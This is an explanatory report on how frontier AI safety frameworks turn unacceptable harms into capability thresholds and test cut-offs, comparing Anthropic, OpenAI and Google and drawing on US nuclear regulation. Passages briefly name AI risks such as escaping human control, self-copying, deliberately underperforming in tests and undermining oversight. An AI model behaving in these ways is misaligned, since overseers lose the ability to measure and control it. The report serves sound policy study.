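# Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and evaluation proxies in frontier AI policy

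## From an unacceptable harm to a test result

In AI policy, risk thresholds, capability thresholds and evaluation proxies connect unacceptable harms to test results that people can check. They appear in frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models ("frontier" models) describe how they find and manage severe risks. Most frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control.

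A developer has to decide whether to release a model before any harm has happened, so it turns its limit on harm into a limit on what the model can do. It works out which abilities a model would need to bring about the harm, picks tests that stand in for those abilities, and expresses the limit as a score on those tests.

Anthropic (2023) published the first framework in September of that year and modelled it loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. The rules became stricter at each higher level of ability, and the company promised to pause training or delay releases if its models advanced faster than its precautions. The promise was conditional because the models it concerned did not exist yet and nobody could specify their safeguards in detail. According to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum,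 an industry body of large developers, this "if-then" structure lets a company avoid paying for safeguards too early or introducing them too late. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on risk reports and a safety roadmap.

Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the UK and South Korea announced voluntary commitments from 16 companies. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated. Each company also agrees to monitor how close its models come to these thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep the risk below them. Companies may define a threshold by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, so long as someone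 can assess whether a model has breached it. That condition favours capabilities, which are easier to test for than the probability of a disaster. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine.

### The layers

A threat model describes a path by which an actor, or the AI system itself, could use a capability to cause a given harm. It specifies the attacker, the tasks the attacker must complete, and where an AI model would help. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask what AI would contribute to it, or start from a capability and ask how people might misuse it; the Frontier Model Forum recommends combining the two. Developers usually write the threat models, with help from outside specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Nobody tests for a path that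 has not been written down, though writing one down does not automatically lead to a test.

Much of a threat model depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Anthropic proposed measuring it by recruiting people about as skilled as real attackers, giving the model to only one group, and comparing how often each group succeeds. The result depends on what the other group may use. Anthropic's baseline in 2023 was search engines and textbooks, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biological threats. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

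A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators set such limits in aviation and nuclear power, and Koessler and colleagues consider them the most legitimate actors to do so for AI. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. Developers have mostly defined the size of the harm without limiting its likelihood. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

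In other industries, an operator whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold adds safety measures and estimates the risk again. Risk estimates for AI are still unreliable, so the main use of a risk threshold is to help set capability thresholds.

A capability threshold is a described level of model ability at which risk is too high without added safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), it is the most common type of threshold in the frameworks. Each developer sets its own. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, approves the threat models behind the thresholds and recommends what to do when a model reaches one. Senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. When a model reaches a threshold, safeguards must usually be in place before release. At OpenAI's highest level,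 "Critical", they must also be in place during development, and development halts until the company has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

Reaching a capability threshold does not by itself rule out release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks use two kinds of threshold in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" marks abilities that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without further safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the developer applies an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to decide whether, with safeguards in place, the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. This second judgement depends on how well the safeguards work and how well society could absorb an attack, which tests of the model's capabilities do not measure.

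Testers can rarely observe a dangerous capability directly, so they use an evaluation proxy, a test or other measurement that stands in for it. The evaluation cut-off is the proxy result they treat as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Anthropic chose a 50% success rate across a list of tasks as its sign that a model was beginning to be able to copy and sustain itself without human help. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. A result above the cut-off usually leads first to more investigation. OpenAI's advisory group can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or it can first ask for a "deep dive", such as probing by human experts or a laboratory study.

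Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, further training (fine-tuning) or computing time. A commercial model may refuse a dangerous task it could perform, and an attacker may later find a better way to prompt it. OpenAI therefore tests versions that rarely refuse, and still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability.

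The last layer is the alert threshold, a test result set below a capability threshold to give early warning. The gap between the two is the safety buffer. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds because a model might otherwise reach a critical level before the company next runs a full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the critical level is and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but Google may move the alert threshold instead if the danger still looks distant.

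### An invented example

Everything in this example is invented, including the numbers.

A government might set a risk threshold under which no AI model may raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing at least a billion dollars by more than one percentage point.

A developer writes a threat model to go with it, in which criminal groups break into company networks, lock the data and demand payment. Five of these groups employ people skilled enough to get into a well-defended company. Each has a 0.1% chance per year of an attack that spreads far enough to do a billion dollars of damage, so the combined chance is about 0.5% a year. Another 35 groups have the motive but nobody with those skills.

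The developer can now ask what kind of model would add more than a point. A model that doubled the odds for the five skilled groups would add half a point, within the limit. A model that could carry out the break-in by itself would give the other 35 groups the one thing they lack. Forty groups at 0.1% each come to just under 4% a year, an increase of about 3.4 points. So the developer sets the capability threshold at a model that can break into a defended company network unaided.

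Evaluators cannot attack a real company to test a model, so the proxy is a simulated network with 30 steps between one employee's laptop and the server that controls everything else. Each model gets ten attempts. A model meets the cut-off if it completes all 30 steps in at least two attempts, and the alert threshold if it completes 15 steps in any attempt.

The developer's first model never gets past step 9, and the developer releases it. The second reaches step 18, which is short of taking over the network but enough to trigger the alert, so the developer tests more often and starts building safeguards. The third model takes over the whole network in three attempts out of ten. Specialists look for a flaw in the simulation that would explain the result and find none, so the developer treats the capability threshold as reached. It adds filters against hacking requests, limits the strongest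 features to customers it has vetted, and tightens security around the files that make up the model. If those measures cannot reduce the risk enough, it does not release the model.

### From the score back to the harm

The third model's score measures its performance in ten runs on a simulated network. The developer must make four inferences to move from that score to a conclusion about a billion-dollar attack.

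1. From the runs to a dependable ability in the simulation. This is a statistical inference, and with a high score it is a comfortable one. An attacker with a 30% success rate and ten independent tries would get through at least once about 97% of the time. Low scores are more treacherous. A model with a true success rate of one in ten would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time, and a tester with better tools might have found a higher rate.

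2. From the simulation to a real defended network. This is a generalisation from one setting to another. The simulation may have no security staff watching for intruders, and its designers planted the weaknesses that the model found. The error can also run the other way, since plenty of real companies are easier to break into than a carefully built test.

3. From the capability to uplift for the groups in the threat model. The 35 groups have to get hold of the model, get past its safeguards, and gain something from it that they could not already get elsewhere.

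4. From uplift to a yearly probability of the harm. This is a forecast about criminals and their victims. Suppose only five of the 35 groups ever took up the model. Ten capable groups would then produce about a 1% chance a year, an increase of half a point, and the model would be within the government's limit after all.

The two versions of the fourth step have the same score and the same capability but opposite verdicts, because they differ in how many criminals adopt a tool. No test of the model can measure that number. For the second model, which only triggered the alert, we must also infer that a model that gets just past halfway today will soon have a successor that finishes.

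### Design runs down, decisions run up

People who design thresholds start with the harm and work towards the tests. Koessler and colleagues first define the risk threshold, then model the paths that lead to the harm, and then identify the capabilities at which risk would exceed the threshold. The choice of tests comes after that. People who decide on a release work back from test scores to the risk of harm, because the scores are what they have.

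The two groups are answering different questions. The designer asks what a model would need to cause the harm. Google, for instance, defines its critical capability levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. These are necessary conditions, which makes them useful for clearing a model. If the harm requires the capability, and any model with the capability would pass the test, then a model that plainly fails the test cannot cause the harm by that path. A finding that a model is clearly below a capability threshold is called a rule-out. Google relies on this reasoning when it deems the risk acceptable for a model below all its thresholds. The reasoning depends on how well the testers elicited the model's capabilities and how completely the threat model lists the paths to harm.

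A pass supports a much weaker conclusion, because harm also requires attackers, access and poor defences. In practice, a high score mostly removes a reason for confidence. Developers' wording can reflect this. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This leaves open whether Astra had those capabilities.

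## Theory: why capability limits stand in for risk limits

Companies want to limit harm, but they cannot yet measure it, so they limit what their models can do instead. Koessler and colleagues defend this as a temporary measure. They argue that risk thresholds are more principled because they concern harm to society directly, but that capability thresholds are easier to check. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions about training and release on the capability thresholds. If risk estimates improve, they think risk thresholds should play a more direct part in those decisions.

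The same trade-off applies to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but it is further removed from harm and a much poorer guide to risk. The EU's AI Act uses compute as a first filter by presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues accept using compute to decide which models need a closer look, but not to decide whether a model is safe to release.

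Their advice dates from June 2024, and practice has only partly followed it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, still describes the field's thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) tries to supply the missing numbers with Bayesian networks, which link events and assign probabilities to the links.

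### What a risk threshold has to specify

According to Koessler and colleagues, a risk threshold has to specify a period, a territory and a rule about causation, as well as a probability and a severity.

A risk threshold needs a unit of exposure, a territory and a rule for which harms count as caused by the model. Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, a twelve-month period would suit a company's planning cycle but would exclude a group that needs several years to develop a biological weapon. Territory is simpler. AI companies sell worldwide, so the limit probably has to be worldwide too. Counting every harm that would not have happened without the model would include a huge number of trivial contributions, so a regulator might count only the direct ones. That rule would include an attack by a malicious user but not the hardship of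 a worker whose job the model replaced.

Many regulators set a series of limits that are stricter for larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear regulator allows a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000. The permitted probability falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths.

A threshold can also limit either the absolute level of risk or only the risk that the model adds, known as marginal risk. For a danger that only AI would create, such as a system escaping human control, the two are the same. Cyberattacks already happen without the model, so for them it makes more sense to limit the increase. Koessler and colleagues want that increase measured in percentage points, not as a proportion of the existing risk, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths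 from sharks.

Added risk has to be measured against a baseline, and it is unclear whether that should be a world without AI, a world with today's models, or a world with today's models except the company's own. Suppose a rule lets each new model add up to one percentage point to the risk that existed just before its release. Ten models that each add 0.9 points would all comply, but together they would add nine points. Including competitors' expected models in the baseline is worse still, because each company could then justify releasing a dangerous model by predicting that others will do the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent baselines.

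### Testing the two premises

The main argument that risk thresholds are more principled is that they let a company compare different harms. It can estimate expected deaths or dollar losses from both biological weapons and cyberattacks, and hold both to one standard. Capability thresholds have no common unit, so a company that sets one for biology and another for hacking may unknowingly tolerate far more risk in one field than in the other. A risk threshold also commits the company before it has a finished model it wants to sell.

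The weak point of a risk threshold is the choice of an acceptable level of risk. Across industries and countries, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million, in UK limits for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. Most regulators seem to have copied their figures from other industries. Maritime regulators tried to weigh costs and benefits properly, but they borrowed the acceptable ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would miss much of AI's potential benefit, including basic scientific advances.

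A risk threshold is principled in that it makes the permitted amount of harm explicit. Whether that amount is right is a value judgement, and a precise-looking probability can hide that. Participants made this point at a meeting that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held during the AI Action Summit, according to the organisers' account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*.

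As for the second premise, a tester can measure capability by running a model on a set of tasks and counting the successes, and an outside body can repeat the test. A risk estimate also needs information about attackers and defences, and there are few past incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers, so neither has all the information needed to estimate risk.

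But much of this difficulty returns when a company sets its capability threshold. Somebody has to judge how much harm a model at that level would cause, which requires the same information about attackers and defences. The capability threshold in effect moves the risk estimate to an earlier date. This has advantages, because specialists can make the estimate once instead of at every release, no particular product depends on the answer, and outsiders have time to dispute it. But a company that wants a lenient threshold can still skew the estimate, and Koessler and colleagues concede that the incentive to do so remains, though it is weaker.

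The alternative is to set capability thresholds without estimating how likely the harm is, as companies mostly seemed to do in 2024. Koessler and colleagues worry that such thresholds will be too strict, because attackers may never get access to the model or society may strengthen its defences. The thresholds could just as well be too lenient if a company underestimates how many attackers would use the model.

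Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing one might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given its own risk estimates, if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This is sensible advice for a company acting in good faith, but it gives other companies a lot of room to justify lax thresholds.

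### The nuclear version

US nuclear regulation has worked roughly this way for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has goals for public health, but in practice it mostly judges plants by the chance of certain events inside them. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, traces how this approach came about.

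In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declared that nuclear plants should place no significant additional risk on the life and health of individuals, and it set two numerical limits. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

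The level below the health objectives has guideline figures for two events. One is core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down. The other is a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate.

| Level | US nuclear regulation | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in words | No significant additional risk to life and health | A severe harm that the developer will not accept |
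| Harm in numbers | Prompt death: 5 in 10 million per plant-year; fatal cancer: 2 in a million per plant-year | Risk threshold |
| Event or ability on the way to harm | Core damage: 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year; large early release: 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Capability threshold |
| What people can check | Performance indicators and inspection findings | Evaluation proxy and cut-off |

The NRC's reason for using the lower figures is close to Koessler and colleagues' reason for using capability thresholds. Its guide *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2011) allows a plant operator, in principle, to use the health objectives in place of the release figure, but the operator would then need a much fuller risk analysis, with more assumptions to defend. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis* describes three levels of analysis. Level 1 runs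 from the first fault to core damage, Level 2 from core damage to a release of radioactive material, and Level 3 from the release to illness, contaminated land and economic loss outside the plant. An operator who stops at core damage or early release can leave out most of Level 3.

Engineers can also check the lower figures against the health objectives, because both are probabilities. In figures from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the risk of early death given a large early release was 1.5 in a million for one of the plants studied, assuming a release as serious as analysts think plausible. If that plant were right at the guideline for such releases, one in 100,000 a year, the risk of early death would be 1.5 in 100 billion a year, more than 30,000 times lower than the health objective. For early deaths, at least, the guideline is much stricter than the objective requires.

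The same kind of check once showed that a stand-in was much stricter than the objectives it represented. In 1986 the Commission proposed that large releases of any kind should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and in 1990 it still believed that this limit was within a factor of ten of the health objectives. By 1993 its staff had found the limit stricter than the objectives by several orders of magnitude, however they defined "large", and the Commission let them stop work on it. Its advisory committee on reactor safety had asked that each lower level be consistent with the one above, and not so strict as to amount to a new policy. An AI developer that has not quantified harm cannot check a capability threshold this way.

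The NRC doesn't decide by the nuclear figures alone, either. Estimates collected in 2016 for 61 US reactors put the yearly chance of a large early release between 8 in 100 million and 3 in 100,000, so the highest was about three times the guideline. The NRC treats its safety goals as "goals" and not limits, and it expects a plant above the guideline to propose only changes that lower the risk or leave it unchanged. Under its 2026 licensing rule, Part 53, applicants now propose their own risk measures and targets and must support them with a systematic risk assessment, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) by the law firm K&L Gates.

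### How far the analogy carries

The nuclear translation works because reactors are well understood. Radioactive material in the core has to escape from the fuel and then from the containment building before it can hurt the public, so nearly all the worst reactor accidents involve core damage. Pumps, valves and power supplies fail often enough for engineers to count the failures and work out how they might combine. In 1988, the NRC asked operators to look for weaknesses, and they produced 74 risk studies covering 106 plants.

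Even with all this data, analysts kept finding failures they had underrated. The NRC's 1990 study of five plants lists several that were less well recognised in 1975, when the first full method for calculating reactor risk appeared. These include leaking seals on coolant pumps and common-mode failures, in which a single cause disables several systems at once. The numbers also leave out some harms. The NRC has no goal for contaminated land, for example, although its staff pointed out after Chernobyl that contamination can be a major part of the damage. The staff thought the tools for predicting it were too weak.

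At the summit meeting, which included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, participants warned against relying on the comparison. Frontier AI systems are new by definition, keep changing, and have little record of accidents. They are also general-purpose, which makes it hard to list the ways they could do harm. Others replied that nuclear power was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

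The history partly supports that reply. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a limit on the frequency of accidents of different sizes in 1967, eight years before anyone had a full method for calculating reactor risk. The lack of good estimates is therefore a poor reason to put off the discussion. But nuclear engineers then developed those estimates by studying similar plants over many years, and AI models change too quickly for that.

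The risk of deliberate attacks is even harder to estimate. In 1980, the NRC's advisers proposed a figure of one in 10,000 for a large-scale fuel melt. They doubted that anyone could confidently demonstrate a much lower figure, partly because of sabotage. Sabotage was a complication in reactor safety, but deliberate attacks are the main path to harm in AI threat models about weapons and hacking, and attackers change their methods when a defence starts to work.

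### The risk left after a model clears its tests

For a capability threshold to stand in for a risk threshold, two conditions have to hold. Models below the capability threshold must pose an acceptable risk. And a model that clears the tests, meaning that it scores below the cut-off, must be unlikely to be above the threshold all the same. A little probability theory shows how the conditions interact. It needs five quantities:

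- p is the chance, before testing, that the model is above the capability threshold.
- m is the miss rate, the chance that a model above the threshold clears the test anyway.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that a model below the threshold fails to clear it.
- r0 is the yearly probability of the harm if the developer releases a model that is below the threshold.
- r1 is the same probability for a model that is above it.

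A model can clear the test in two ways. Either it is above the threshold and the test misses it, which has probability pm, or it is below the threshold and sets off no false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that a cleared model is really above the threshold is therefore

q = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

and the risk from releasing it is

r0(1 − q) + r1q.

In an invented example, p and f are both 0.2, r0 is 0.0001, r1 is 0.01, and society will accept a risk of 0.0005. Of 1,000 such models, 200 are above the threshold and 800 are below it. A test with a miss rate of 0.1 clears 20 of the 200 and 640 of the 800. About 3% of the cleared models are then above the threshold, and the risk from a cleared model is about 0.0004, which is within the limit. With a miss rate of 0.4, the test clears 80 of the 200, so about 11% of the cleared models are above the threshold and the risk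 is about 0.0012, more than twice the limit. The model clears the test in both cases, and the developer can't tell from its score which risk it is taking.

| Case | Chance that the model is above the threshold | Remaining risk | Within the 0.0005 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | 0.0021 | No |
| Miss rate 0.1 | 3% | 0.0004 | Yes |
| Miss rate 0.4 | 11% | 0.0012 | No |
| Miss rate 0.1, but p is 0.5 | 11% | 0.0012 | No |
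| Miss rate 0.1, but r1 is 0.1 | 3% | 0.0031 | No |
| Miss rate 0.4, but r1 is 0.001 | 11% | 0.0002 | Yes |

With the original numbers, the developer can accept a miss rate of up to about 0.13. Lowering the cut-off would reduce misses but cause more false alarms. If it cut the miss rate to 0.05 and raised the false-alarm rate to 0.4, the remaining risk would fall to about 0.0003, but the developer would wrongly flag 320 of the 800 models below the threshold instead of 160.

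The starting probability matters as much as the test. If p rises to 0.5, the test with the 0.1 miss rate leaves the same risk as the poor test did before. A developer that runs last year's test on a much stronger model can get the same reassuring result even though the remaining risk is much higher.

The result also depends on r1, the risk from a model above the threshold. If r1 is ten times higher than the developer thought, even the good test leaves a risk of 0.0031. If it is ten times lower, the poor test is good enough. Better capability tests cannot resolve this uncertainty, because they improve only m and f. Both r0 and r1 are risk estimates, and Koessler and colleagues favoured capability thresholds because such estimates are unreliable. If r0 is itself above the limit, even a perfect test will not help, because the threshold is in the wrong place.

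### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, risk jumps at the capability threshold, by a factor of 100 in the example. But a real model just below a threshold is probably about as dangerous as one just above it.

It also covers a single test, and developers run many. Suppose a developer adds two more tests with the same error rates as the poor one, and clears a model only if it passes all three. If the errors are independent, together the tests miss a model above the threshold only 6.4% of the time, and the remaining risk drops to 0.0004, as low as with the good test. But the tests may share a weakness, as in the common-mode failures of the nuclear studies. If the testers' prompts bring out too little of the model's ability, all three tests can miss the same models, and the extra two add nothing.

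Separate harms can also add up. Five unrelated harms, each with a yearly risk of 0.0004, would all meet the 0.0005 limit, but their combined risk would be about 0.002. Regulators elsewhere have dealt with this by dividing up a total. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast) and now allow 100 in a million for all three combined. The NRC's advisers supported a rule that no single issue should use up more than about 10% of any numerical objective. Abilities in different fields can also combine. For example, a terrorist group could use one model's hacking skills to steal another model with more knowledge of biology.

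Finally, all five quantities describe conditions on the day of the test. Attackers may later find better prompts or tools, and their targets may improve their defences, so r1 can rise or fall. The NRC expects plant operators to keep monitoring the effects of changes it has approved. An AI developer can do something similar while the model runs on its own servers, where the developer can still add safeguards or cut off access. If the developer has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, it cannot take them back.

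## Policy texts and surveys: how the layers are written down

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all replaced or supplemented their frameworks in 2026, so comparisons from 2025 are out of date. Google published version 3.1 in April 2026 and Anthropic version 3.4 in July. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That version still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late that month, the company was still working on a framework for the structured safety arguments it wants before large training runs.

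OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new rules in California and the EU. When it announced this framework in May, it kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, which it mentions in the *System Card* for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models (Anthropic, 2026).

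| Layer | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | "Severe" or "significant", without figures | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Catastrophic", without a general figure |
| Limit on its likelihood | None | None | None |
| Fields with thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
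| Wording of the thresholds | Mostly the harm a model would add | Mostly what a model can do or help someone do | Mostly what a model can do or replace, plus the pace of AI progress |
| Baseline for uplift | A world without generative AI | Tools available in 2021 | The best AI models of 2023, for novel weapons |
| Tests and cut-offs | Outside the framework | Outside the framework, but set in advance | Not specified in advance |
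| Model below every threshold | Risk counts as acceptable | No threshold-specific safeguards required | Risk reports still cover it if it is public |
| Model above a threshold | Release if the remaining risk is acceptable | Safeguards before release, or during development at the Critical level | The company's planned safeguards and a published risk analysis |

### How bad the harm has to be

Google defines neither "severe" nor "significant", so an outsider cannot tell which word fits an attack that kills 200 people. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is more specific and concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19.

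OpenAI sets different thresholds for harm in its two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Its dollar threshold is more than a hundred times lower, but the capability thresholds are almost the same. The governance framework sorts capabilities into three tiers. For biological weapons and hacking, OpenAI took most of the wording of Tiers 2 and 3 from its existing High and Critical thresholds.

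If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from the harm figure, a much smaller figure should have led to lower thresholds. In biology, the thresholds could reasonably stay the same, since the ability to make a known pathogen could lead to 50 deaths or 5,000. That explanation is less plausible for hacking. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage by a common estimate, without any help from a frontier model, so a billion-dollar attack requires much less capability than one that costs hundreds of billions. OpenAI seems more likely to have kept its existing thresholds and attached them to the figure that lawmakers had chosen.

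### Thresholds worded by outcome and by ability

Google defines most of its critical levels by outcome. A model reaches the cyber level if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", and the levels for weapons and manipulation use the same phrase. OpenAI mostly defines its levels by what a model can do. A model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. The Critical level requires a model to do much more without human help.

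The same model can cross a threshold under one wording but not the other. In the invented ransomware example, the third model crosses a threshold worded by ability regardless of how many gangs adopt it, but whether it crosses one worded by outcome depends on how many do.

A threshold worded in terms of outcomes can adjust when defences improve. If hospitals and banks patch their systems, a model may no longer add much harm, even if the company has done nothing to make it safer. The disadvantage is that no test result can settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, so every release decision again depends on an unreliable estimate of harm.

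When a threshold is worded as a capability, the developer makes that estimate in advance. OpenAI gives the result in a table that pairs each threshold with a short statement of risk. A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic relevant training who want to make known weapons. The stated risk is that terrorists will use such weapons significantly more often. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much more often, or explain why the increase begins at this level of help.

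Google's text refers to both capabilities and harms but doesn't explain how they connect. It defines critical levels as the minimal capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm, but its published misuse levels mostly describe the harm. The capabilities are presumably listed in Google's internal threat models. Outsiders can't check whether that list is complete or whether a model without those capabilities would be unable to cause severe harm.

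"Expected harm" is also ambiguous. Suppose a model adds one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, which is ten extra deaths a year on average. The model crosses Google's threshold if "severe scale" describes the attack, but it may not if the phrase describes the average number of deaths.

The wording of a threshold also changes what it means to clear a model. If a level is defined by added harm, Google's rule that a model below every level poses an acceptable risk is close to true by definition, because a model that adds little harm poses little risk. The only uncertainty is whether the model is in fact below the level. OpenAI's High threshold is defined by a particular ability, so clearing a model also relies on the assumption, which could be false, that models without that ability don't meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm.

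### Who gets the help, and compared with what

Many thresholds for weapons describe uplift, which lies between a model's own abilities and the harm. They differ in how closely they specify the people involved. Google's critical level for weapons covers "low to medium resourced actors". OpenAI's High level covers anyone with a basic relevant technical background. For known weapons, Anthropic gives people with undergraduate degrees in science or engineering as an example.

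Anthropic is most specific about novel weapons. It considers a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model reaches the threshold if it lets this team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. An evaluator could design a study from that description, though it would be very expensive. The phrase "low to medium resourced actors" leaves the evaluator to choose the participants, so a developer could get a different result by choosing graduates instead of schoolchildren.

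The policies also measure uplift against different baselines. Google compares the model with a world without generative AI, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with the best AI models of 2023. By 2023 chatbots could already explain a good deal of laboratory science, so the same model shows less uplift against Anthropic's baseline than against the others. But all three baselines are fixed, which avoids comparing each new model with a slightly more dangerous predecessor.

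Competitors' models become relevant again at the next step, when a company decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Google may take into account that another public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. It can also accept weaker security for a model's weights if other companies protect similar models no better. A developer can therefore report that a model has crossed a threshold measured against a world without AI, and still release it because similar models are already on the market.

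OpenAI allows the tests themselves to limit which harms get a threshold. OpenAI tracks a field only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure capabilities that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe.
- It would be new, in that nobody could bring it about in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- It would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

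Fields that fall short become "research categories", which get further study but no High or Critical thresholds. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as a model's ability to copy itself and to underperform deliberately in tests. Measurability is a sensible requirement for a threshold, but it is unrelated to how dangerous something is. In the governance framework, OpenAI explains that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It simplifies even within a tracked field, using its biological tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category because it considers biological weapons potentially worse.

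### Google's tracked levels

In version 3.1, Google added two "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with the same kind of attacker as the critical level but a smaller attack. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to find out and use details of the setting where it runs.

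A tracked level marks a danger in its own right, unlike an alert threshold, which warns that a model is approaching a critical level. A model that reaches a tracked level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, but Google requires a full safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, only at a critical level.

A model reaches the stealth level when Google "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and a lack of evidence counts towards reaching the level. The weapons level instead requires Google to find that the model gives uplift. OpenAI's practice has been similar to Google's rule for the stealth level. It has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

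Google's framework has no tracked level for cyberattacks or manipulation. A model that helped criminals carry out significant but not severe attacks could therefore fall below every level in the framework and count as acceptable. Google's other safety policies might stop such a model, and Google may add more tracked levels later.

### How fast is too fast

The thresholds for AI research are easier to compare because the companies describe the same danger, which is that AI systems speed up the development of better ones until nobody can keep up with the risks. Each company uses two kinds of threshold, one for replacing or assisting researchers and one for the speed of progress.

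A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps as much as giving every researcher at the company a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. Google has one critical level for a model that can do the work of any of its teams improving AI at about the same cost. It has another for a model that has already made AI progress "substantially" faster than historical rates, but it gives no figure for "substantially".

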